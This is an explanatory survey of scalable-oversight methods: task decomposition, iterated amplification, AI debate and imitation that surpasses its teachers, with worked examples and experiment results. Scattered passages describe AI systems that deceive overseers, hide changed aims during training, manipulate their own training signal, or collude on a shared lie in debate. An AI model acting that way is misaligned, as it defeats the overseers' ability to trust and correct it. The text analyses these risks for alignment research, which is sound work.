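Newer models split problems up without a special prompt. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its o1 model "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones" through reinforcement learning (training on a reward). *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained this way with closely related models that were not. On one question about medical concepts, DeepSeek-V3 failed when asked directly and when given a chain-of-thought prompt. It succeeded only when the prompt set out which steps to take. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, took those steps without being told to.

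Prompts that tell such a model how to reason therefore add little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked three reasoning models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each. Adding "think step by step" raised average accuracy by about 3 per cent for two models and lowered it by about 3 per cent for the third, while the answers took 20 to 80 per cent longer. Least-to-most prompting also relies on worked examples, which can worsen a reasoning model's performance. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cites DeepSeek's finding that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models to leave out chain-of-thought instructions and to try a prompt without examples first.

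Splitting tasks is still useful, but developers now do it through training and by dividing work among several models, rather than through prompts. In one case in *D-CORE* (2026), a small model used 1,616 tokens to reason about a request that involved software tools. When the researchers had the model split the request into three parts and gave it the parts one by one, it got the right answer in 799 tokens. They note that such prompts don't always work, so they trained the model to split requests. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a separate model to write subquestions, which then guide a reasoning model during its own training. OpenAI suggests that developers have a reasoning model plan a job and cheaper models carry out the steps.

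Least-to-most prompting does not train the model, and nobody checks whether the model's answers are true. The model writes the subproblems, answers them, and then relies on its own answers. In one of the DROP failures, the question was what percentage of a city's residents in 2000 did not belong to two or more races. The text gave 2.18 per cent for people of two or more races, but the model added an unrelated 3.64 per cent and got 5.82. It then correctly subtracted 5.82 from 100 and answered 94.18. The final step looks fine to anyone who does not go back to the text. A deceptive system could plant such an error.

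*AGISF Week 4* suggests that the technique might make a model's output easier to supervise, because a person can inspect the list of subproblems. But someone would still have to inspect it and know what to do about an error.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues use decomposition to produce a training signal. They start with an overseer, H, and a model in training, M. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. In the 2018 version, it works like this:

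1. H receives a question, Q, and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. M answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number of times.
3. H uses the answers to decide on a final answer, A.

M then trains to output A when given only Q. It does not see the subquestions, so it has to learn to reach the same answer in one go. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calls this step distillation. In its simplest form, distillation is behaviour cloning, with the same loss as before, except that the teacher is Amp(M) instead of a person working alone. The new model then takes the place of the old one as H's assistant, and the process repeats:

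$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amp}(M_n))$$

H is the same person throughout. The teacher improves because H has better help each time, and the student keeps chasing it.

Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves. A search procedure uses the network many times to look further ahead, and finds better moves than the network would suggest alone. The network then learns to predict what the search would choose, which improves the next search. The big difference is that iterated amplification has no outside check like the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Its only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and combines the results.

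### Two rounds with a parcel

One task from the 2018 experiments is a good small example. Suppose eight people pass a parcel around, each always to the same person. Person 1 passes to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 7, and 7 back to 1. The overseer can look up who any one person passes to, but can ask at most three questions in total before answering.

In the first round, M answers at random, so the overseer works without its help. To find who holds the parcel after two passes if it starts with person 1, the overseer looks up that 1 passes to 4 and 4 passes to 2, and answers "2". The overseer answers many such questions about many different lists of who passes to whom. M trains on the questions and answers until it can immediately answer where a parcel will be after two passes.

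In the second round, the overseer has to say who holds the parcel after four passes from person 1. The overseer asks M where it will be after two passes from 1, and M answers "2". The overseer then asks where it will be after two passes from 2, and M answers "3". The overseer correctly answers "3" without having to look at anybody in between. M then trains on four-pass questions and learns to answer those directly too.

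A third round would use M's four-pass answers to work out eight passes. Odd numbers need one extra lookup, so the overseer never asks more than three questions. The real experiments went up to 63 passes among 64 people, which takes five such rounds. An overseer working alone would need 63 lookups for the longest questions.

However, errors spread upwards. Suppose that M reproduces the overseer's answer 99 per cent of the time at each level, and that one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil the result. M is then right about two passes 99 per cent of the time. To be right about four passes, it needs two correct subanswers and a correct copy of the result, so its accuracy is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. By the fifth level, its accuracy falls to 0.99³¹, or 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. M was always slightly less accurate than Amp(M), and Amp(M) was slightly less accurate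 on each level than M was on the level below. M therefore has to learn each level very well before the next one depends on it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks that a computer can solve exactly, so they could score the results. In each task, M received a large set of facts, such as a network or a table of values, and had to answer questions about it.

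| Task | Question | How the overseer splits it | Calls to the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k moves? | Ask about half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is x, given a long chain of definitions? | Look up the definition of x and evaluate what it mentions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all entries that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
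| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that x is in? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the way and ask the distance from there | 24,000 |

The overseer in these experiments was a short program that could split each kind of question. It could also look up single facts, such as whether two points in the network were connected, and the answers were always correct. To reduce calls to the overseer, the researchers trained another model to imitate how it split questions and combined answers, and used this model to help produce M's training data. The tasks started with 8 items and grew to 64 as M improved.

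For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. Both methods solved all five tasks. Amplification needed at most modestly more training steps and used about twice as much computation per question. This result met the researchers' goal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that they aimed to match ordinary supervised learning with less information and did not expect to beat it.

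Amplification reduced the overseer's effort. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, which would be far too expensive if an expert had to supply them, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer. M still trained on a very large number of examples, but the imitator and M generated them. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because each of these splits follows a short, fixed rule that is easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls.

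In the shortest-path task, the most interesting of the five, the overseer does more than halve the problem. To find the first point on the way from x to y, it queries M for one suggestion, then gets a second either from M or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both are possible first steps, it queries M about distances and keeps whichever seems closer to y. The overseer's help therefore slightly improves the answers of a slightly unreliable M, and the improvement builds up over training.

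It wasn't obvious in advance that this would work, because M starts out giving random answers to a teacher that depends on them, and the target changes every time M improves. The experiments show that training can converge on the right answers even though M is never given them. But a program did all the splitting, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up the messy problems the method is intended for, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

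### The case for amplification

Cotra describes a trade-off between training a system with rewards for results and training it to imitate people closely. With rewards, the system may discover better methods than any person knows, but it may also find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Imitation is safer but keeps the system roughly at the human level. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past that level by imitation alone. At every step, the model M copies an overseer who is using a few assistants sensibly.

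The demands on the overseer are also modest. OpenAI assumes that the overseer can identify smaller components of a task and do very small instances of it. In OpenAI's example, a person can't judge the security of a large computer network, but could divide the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. The person could also tell whether a particular line in a log file looked suspicious. Tasks between these two levels are handled by splitting them further.

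The split does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that M has something to learn from even if ten copies of M and an overseer do a job just 10 per cent better than one copy. A company would need a much larger gain to justify hiring ten people. Copies of M can also work one after another on a problem that can't be done in parallel, and they don't compete for promotion. Human organisations regularly achieve things that no individual could, despite their problems with politics and incentives.

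Another argument for decomposition is that M can learn H's values without anyone writing them down as a reward. Suppose that H has to choose between two designs for a public transport system. H might ask copies of M to estimate the costs of each, find out which groups of passengers would be worse off, and look for risks. H then has to decide how much a cheaper system is worth if it serves some districts badly. Data can't settle that question, but M learns from H's answer, so it learns what H cares about as well as learning about transport.

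Hubinger explains that perfect training would produce a model that behaves like an enormous tree of people, each of whom can consult others below them. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". No real training run would reach it, since that would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. But HCH is a useful way to picture the method's goal, which is that M could in principle learn to answer any question that a very large, patient and well-organised group of people could answer.

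### What has to hold

All of this depends first on the overseer being able to split hard questions and combine the answers. Cotra's strong version of this requirement is that there is some level of general ability above which a person can eventually solve any problem, given enough time, memory and equally able assistants, and that some people are above it. Hubinger doubts this because some problems may need a flash of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce by dividing up the work. Zhou and colleagues met the same difficulty with mathematics problems, where finding a good way to split a problem was most of the work of solving it. Experiments with people can test whether they are able to split questions and combine answers in practice.

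A second requirement is that distillation does not change what M is trying to do. M may learn to give the right answers in training while acquiring a different aim that affects its behavior only later. Any capable imitator carries this risk, but it matters more here because the next teacher relies on M. Hubinger considers having Amp(M) check M for deception every time the target changes, using tools that look inside the model. The overseer would then have help from a model at least as capable as the ones M has learned from. That may not be enough, because deception could be easier to hide than to find, a question Hubinger leaves open.

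Amplification must not corrupt M's aims either. Cotra hopes that if each copy of M behaves as a decent human assistant would, a group of them directed by a person will too. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserving alignment" is not a well-defined idea, and that the process might produce powerful agents within the system that try to manipulate it. The first objection seems right, at least as a warning. An assistant that can only book meetings has few chances to do harm, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a far more capable successor would do with the same aims.

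M has some influence over its own training because its answers to subquestions affect the overseer's final answer, which M then has to predict. This is harmless if M optimizes only its answer to the current question. But Hubinger notes that a model that also optimizes for later questions might give simpler, less useful answers to make the overseer easier to predict.

The safety argument also applies mainly to the version in which M imitates Amp(M). Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications they would instead use Amp(M) to learn a reward function and train M to maximise it. This would bring back M's incentive to mislead the overseer, although an overseer with several assistants is harder to fool than one without.

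### The novel in pieces

Decomposition suits the ten-minute overseer rather well. One of ten claims in the summary of the 300-page novel might be that a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. Even at the slow end of Bowman and colleagues' range, someone can read six pages in ten minutes and say whether they contain that scene.

If the novel has ten chapters of 30 pages, each chapter contains five six-page passages. Training could go up through the levels:

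1. People read passages from many novels and say whether a given event happens in them. M learns to do the same.
2. An overseer has to say whether an event happens in a whole chapter. The overseer asks M about each of the five passages and combines the answers, and M learns to answer for chapters.
3. An overseer has to answer for a whole novel, and asks M about each of the ten chapters. M learns to answer for novels.
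4. An overseer has to judge a summary, and asks M about each of its ten claims.

Distillation reduces the overseer's last step to reading ten short answers. Without it, the overseer would have to check each of ten claims against 50 passages. Those 500 checks would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each.

This deals with the problem of the missing scene, because if the answer is no for all 50 passages, the scene is not in the book. But all 50 answers have to be right. If M wrongly reports the scene in 1 per cent of passages, there is about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false report somewhere in the book. A report of a scene is easy to check: the overseer can ask M which chapter it is in, then which passage, and then read those six pages. This would also catch a dishonest M that tried to protect a false claim, but the overseer has time for only one such check and would have to pick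 that claim.

A wrong "no" is harder to catch, since the overseer would have to read the whole book to find the scene that M overlooked. It is also less dangerous, because it leads the overseer to reject a good summary instead of accepting a bad one.

Checking whether the summary omits anything important requires splitting the task differently. The overseer could ask M for the main event of each chapter and compare the list with the summary. This works if the important events look important when they happen. In a detective story, the decisive clue may be a remark about the weather on page 40, and a reader who has only that passage has no reason to mention it. *AGISF Week 4* raises a similar worry that the broad plot can get lost in the method of Wu and colleagues, whose model summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries.

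The same thing can happen with claims that every passage seems to support. Suppose the narrator describes a visit to a brother in chapter two and admits in chapter ten that the brother was already dead. Someone who reads only the chapter two passage will correctly report that it describes a visit. The overseer could catch the mistake by also asking whether anything later in the book casts doubt on the visit, but would have to think of that question without having read the novel.

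## Debate: the overseer judges between two rival systems

In iterated amplification, the overseer has to think of the right subquestions. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which wins by finding the question that exposes its rival. Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each system gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
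4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss. Each system trains to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge's instructions could simply be to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing". One model can play both sides, as Go programs do in training, and a reward model can judge most of the debates in place of people. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate, on the theory that a system trained this way opens with the answer it could best defend.

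Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a system that lies will usually lose, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises doubts about whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much more persuasive than they are. Later experiments with language bear on both doubts and have reached conflicting results.

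Unlike a barrister, neither system has a side to defend. Both may choose the true answer, and then there is nothing to argue about.

### Alaska or Bali

Suppose the judge asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

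The judge would have been wrong to stop early. Bali looked obviously right after the opening answers because the judge had forgotten about the passport, and Alaska looked right one statement later because the judge didn't know about the expedited service. The debate therefore ends when one system has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, however sure the judge felt earlier.

The full case for either destination is a tree in which each statement has many possible replies and each reply has many of its own, too many for anyone to read. A debate follows only one path through the tree, so it leaves out many topics, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. But if both systems are strong, each made its choices along that path because it expected the alternatives to go worse for it. Bob's win on passports is therefore evidence that Bob would also have won on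 beaches or prices. Similarly, a beginner who watches one game between two Go professionals learns something about who is better, even without being able to evaluate any of the moves.

This only works if the debaters cannot keep changing the subject. If Alice had answered the point about expedited passports with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. Refuting one of an opponent's points must also be enough to win. In a school debating contest, a team loses marks for every argument it leaves unanswered, but here that rule would force the debaters to work through the whole tree. A judge may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one refuted point. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

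The example is a little too simple. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai asked why a strong Alice would raise the passport at all, knowing that Bob had a good reply. If honesty is the best strategy, both systems would most likely give the same answer at once. Irving agreed that it was unclear what near-perfect debates would look like.

### From checking answers to judging arguments

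To work out precisely how much a judge could learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that answers yes or no and runs in polynomial time. When the question doubles in length, the program's running time grows by at most some fixed factor, such as four or eight. Exponential time grows much faster, since it can double with every extra symbol. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as practical, and here it represents what the judge can do alone.

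The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra statement in the debate adds one of them to the formula:

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Class of problems | Corresponding way to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| One | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | Reward for an answer the judge approves |
| Two | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Debate with one reply |
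| A fixed number, $n$ | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P | Debate with $n$ statements |
| A number that grows with the question | The same, with more alternations | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

In the first row, the judge answers the question q unaided. The system learns to copy those answers, as a student imitates a teacher, so it cannot do better than the judge.

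In the second row, the system finds an answer x and the judge only checks it. For example, filling in a large sudoku may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished grid. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

The third row adds a reply, so the formula becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes". In the holiday example, x is a destination, y is any rival destination, and the judge, H, compares the two. If the judge can reliably compare any two places, Alice can win only by naming the best one, because otherwise Bob would name a better one. This holds even if the judge cannot find the best place in the world or confirm that Alaska is the best.

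Debates with more statements can settle harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem. The proof is short because it uses a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of alternating moves whose final position is easy to score. In debate, the two systems make the moves and H scores the final position. Almost all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. If the two were equal, the higher rows of the table would add nothing.

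### Sixteen numbers and one check

Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question by checking only a tiny part of it. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. The judge asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice then has to split that half the same way.

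| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but the debate would still have narrowed her false count to a single false claim. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

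The judge added four pairs of numbers and tested one number. A debate over a range of about a billion numbers would need 30 splits, and the judge would still test only one number.

The same method works for a long simulation, such as a model of the planets. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The method is less simple to apply when the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose random outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result, and Bob could not point to any one step as wrong.

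*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge generally needs to read very little. For a calculation with about a million steps, one debater can write out every step, the other can point to a single step, and the judge reads at most 23 bits of the record.

### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes a mistake within it. The theorem doesn't cover human judges, who get tired and prefer some conclusions to others.

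Debate also assumes optimal play. In the prime-counting game, if Bob can't count primes, he will point to the wrong half, and Alice can win with a false count. The judge cannot detect this, because a debate between two weak players looks much like one between two strong players. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* shows that if the judge can't assume optimal play and accepts only what a polynomial-time program could verify, debate reaches only NP instead of PSPACE, and the judge could already reach NP by checking a single answer.

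Optimal play may require an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, points out that the original framework assumes an honest debater who can run a simulation for exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. Later theorems are attempts to remove this assumption.

The classes may also be a poor model of people. In the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one commenter noted that a person can solve a small enough NP-hard puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. The classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a limited amount of time. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, but it does establish that debate doesn't have to fail on hard questions just because the judge is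 weak.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The experimenters again simulated a capability gap by hiding information from the judge.

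The judge was a small neural network. The researchers trained one version to name the digit from six pixels and another to name it from four, with the pixels picked at random from the parts of the image that contained ink. The judge was right only 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. The researchers then kept its weights fixed during the debates, so it could not learn from them.

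One debater was honest and the other lied. They took turns revealing one pixel from an image of a digit, until they had revealed four or six in total. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick real ones that made a 5 look like a 6. In the main version, each debater had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely won.

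The debaters were not trained networks. A search program chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations and consulting the judge on where they led. For every image, the researchers played the game against all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of the nine succeeded. Because the search was noisy, taking the best of nine would have flattered the liar, so they averaged each lie over three games. (Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was only one or two points lower.)

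| Accuracy, or honest player's win rate (%) | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar does not commit to a digit | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| – honest player moves first | 51.0 | 67.4 |
| – liar moves first | 68.4 | 81.5 |
| Debate, both commit to a digit in advance | 85.2 | 88.9 |
| – honest player moves first | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| – liar moves first | 86.7 | 90.4 |

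The judge did far better than with random pixels, even though half of the pixels it saw came from an opponent whose goal was to make it fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

Making the liar commit to one digit accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. Without this rule, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, who could start by hinting at a 6 and switch to an 8 when that looked more promising. The honest player therefore had to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels. When the liar had to commit, the honest player could use every pixel to rule out a single digit.

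Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. This meant an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general mathematical model. The world is a list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing true ones. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the debater's reasons for choosing it. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the honest debater wins by revealing them all. If it depends on even one more, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether all of ten safety checks passed, and they did. The honest debater has to reveal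 all ten results, while the liar only has to leave them out. A liar can also stall by raising alarming points that each take the honest debater a turn to answer.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the result depends heavily on who speaks first, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This warning sign can be checked without ground truth. The MNIST results fit this pattern. Speaking order changed the honest player's win rate by 14 to 17 points when the liar could switch digits, but by only about three points when both players had to commit to one.

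The 88.9 per cent result shows that a contest over which true evidence to reveal can help a weak judge. It supports little more than that, because the judge was a program, the debaters could query it thousands of times before each move, and, most importantly, neither debater could present false evidence. The experiment hardly tests the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, since the liar's only false statement was the digit itself.

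Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a game closer to real debate. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and can say anything to a judge who can't see it, but each may reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie consistent with the first. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The judge can learn about more than that one pixel, because a player who leaves a claim about a colour unchallenged while still able to reveal a pixel has effectively conceded it. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers never ran a proper experiment.

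### The same tree as amplification

Irving thought of debate while trying to understand amplification, and the two are closely related. PSPACE can be defined by games of polynomial length between two opponents, which is debate. It can also be defined by recursion of polynomial depth, in which a problem calls on smaller problems that call on smaller ones, which is amplification. In theory, then, the two methods should be able to answer similar questions. (A later proof, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gets amplification to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so the match may not be exact.)

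The parts of amplification also correspond to parts of debate. The model that answers subquestions corresponds to one debater, and combining the answers corresponds to judging. Choosing the subquestions corresponds to the other debater, except that in debate a system chooses them to expose its rival's mistakes.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave an example of a bias that amplification could miss and debate could expose. Some well-meaning people use amplification to assess a job applicant. They break the decision into questions about education and experience, and the applicant's name biases their answers. They could correct this if they asked whether the name was affecting them, but nobody thinks to ask. A debater who would win by pointing out the bias has a strong incentive to do so.

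Debate can also be much shorter than amplification. If there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations and the judge can compare two at a time, a debate needs only two statements, one naming the best destination and one naming the strongest challenger. Amplification has to compare the destinations as in a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds. Christiano's main argument for debate was similar, that an error deep in an amplification tree may be in a branch that training never visits, but a debater can steer the argument straight to it.

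The advantage disappears if the debater isn't good enough. Irving's example is a debate about whether black swans exist when there is exactly one in the world. An honest system can win by pointing to the swan, but it has to find it first, whereas amplification at least tries to search everywhere.

Debate's other drawback is that, unlike the basic version of amplification, it trains systems to win a judge's approval and relies on the opponent to make dishonesty a losing strategy. Irving and colleagues note that each method can borrow from the other. Amplification could train its questioner as an adversary, which would remove debate's advantage in finding good subquestions, and debaters could start by learning from arguments that people wrote.

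### Ten minutes to judge an argument about a novel

The overseer with ten minutes and a 300-page novel is now the judge. Alice says the summary is accurate. Bob says it isn't, because the mother never confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. If the scene exists, Alice only has to say where it is. She names pages 212 to 214. Even a slow reader can read three pages in five minutes and see that the scene is not there.

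With decomposition, the overseer had time to check only one of the model's answers and had to guess which one to check. In debate, Bob chooses which answer to check. He also helps with the cases that were hardest to split up. If the summary says the narrator visited a brother who was already dead, Bob can quote the admission in chapter ten. If it leaves out the remark about the weather that solves the mystery, Bob can show the overseer page 40 alongside the last chapter. The overseer would not have thought to ask about either problem.

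The judge has to be able to trust the quotations. Irving and colleagues stress that revealed evidence must be impossible to fake, so the pages have to come from the book itself and not from the debaters.

The same game can also produce the summary. Each system writes one, then they argue about which is better. Irving described this for a 300-page book with a malicious argument buried in the middle, where the rival only needs to point to the bad passage. Since a mistake anywhere can lose the debate, each system should start with the best summary it can write.

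Debate is less helpful when no single page decides the matter. Suppose the summary calls a marriage "mostly happy". Alice can quote tender scenes and Bob can quote quarrels, all of them genuine. Alice could instead commit to a count, say 24 friendly scenes out of 30, and let Bob challenge any one of them. Irving and colleagues think this works well when the evidence can simply be added up, but are unsure about other cases. Wei Dai pointed out that if Alice makes 30 uncertain judgments, a few will be overconfident even if she is honest, and Bob can search for the worst one and attack only that.

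Bob also has to notice the mistake. If both systems miss it, or neither can locate the flaw in a long argument, the judge learns nothing from the debate.

### Biased judges and persuasive systems

People tend to accept a bad argument for something they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's reply may depend on facts that both systems accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest having several judges vote, choosing people who judge well, training them, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that would make a good judge better but give a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed ever more skilful confirmation. A threshold of ability may separate these cases, though this is only an intuition, and nobody knew whether most people were above it.

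An obvious objection to debate is that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like a terrible idea. Irving and colleagues share this concern, but say that their attempts to remove it seemed to make things worse. For instance, rewarding both systems when both are honest would require defining honesty in advance, which nobody can do. The systems might instead learn to agree on the same lie, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

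The opponent is a safeguard only if it is about as capable as the liar. *How to Avoid Debate* questions whether it is realistic to assume two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Using one model for both sides helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model argues equally well for true and false answers. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two systems that have become honest get no practice at catching lies, so they may forget how, and the first one to start lying again would win for a while. A losing debater may also try a bold lie, much as a Go player who is behind starts a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

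## Can a student become better than its teacher?

Imitation helps across a capability gap only if the student can become better than the teacher. The simplest argument that it can't is that behaviour cloning trains the student to give the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. More data only makes the student a closer copy. If the teacher judges 70 per cent of summaries correctly, a perfect copy does too, however large the student is.

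Adding more teachers does not raise the ceiling by itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for a student with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. Suppose there are $k$ teachers, each equally likely to answer any given question, and teacher $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The cloning loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the average:

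$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The student's expected score is then the average of the teachers' scores, and an average cannot be higher than the best of them.

A student can become better than its teachers if their mistakes differ and cancel out, or if it already knows things they don't.

### Three teachers and a vote

Suppose three teachers judge whether summaries are accurate. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so a student that learns the majority answer is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such teachers, it would be right 92 per cent of the time.

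The student can learn the majority answer without anyone counting the votes. If two of the three teachers say yes, cloning trains the student to give "yes" a probability of two-thirds. A student that picks its answers at random with these probabilities is right 70 per cent of the time, as the proof requires, but one that always gives its most likely answer is right 78.4 per cent of the time. In language models, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1 the model uses its probabilities as they are. At 0.5, two-thirds and one-third become 80 and 20 per cent, and near 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

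If the teachers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as each teacher, and the student gains nothing. Real teachers probably share some mistakes but not all. Suppose a fifth of the summaries are of novels with an unreliable narrator, and every teacher believes the narrator and gets the summary wrong. On the rest, each teacher is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time, so each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. The majority of three is then right 76.6 per cent of the time. With a thousand teachers, the majority would be right very close to 80 per cent of the time, which is the limit because every teacher gets the unreliable narrators wrong.

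A student can become better than its teacher even when it learns from only one, if that teacher's mistakes are random. A teacher who usually knows the answer but sometimes guesses will give the right answer more often than any wrong one, and the student can learn to give it every time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a student can surpass teachers who each know a different subject and guess on the others.

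### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from ten months of records from the website Lichess, which contain about a billion games. The training data included only players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models were given the moves and results, but not the ratings or the rules of chess. The researchers calculated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

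At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. At high temperatures, they did not play better than the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players at all.

Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a few positions. On average, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points, but in some positions by more than five. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments, so the most popular move is better than a typical player's move.

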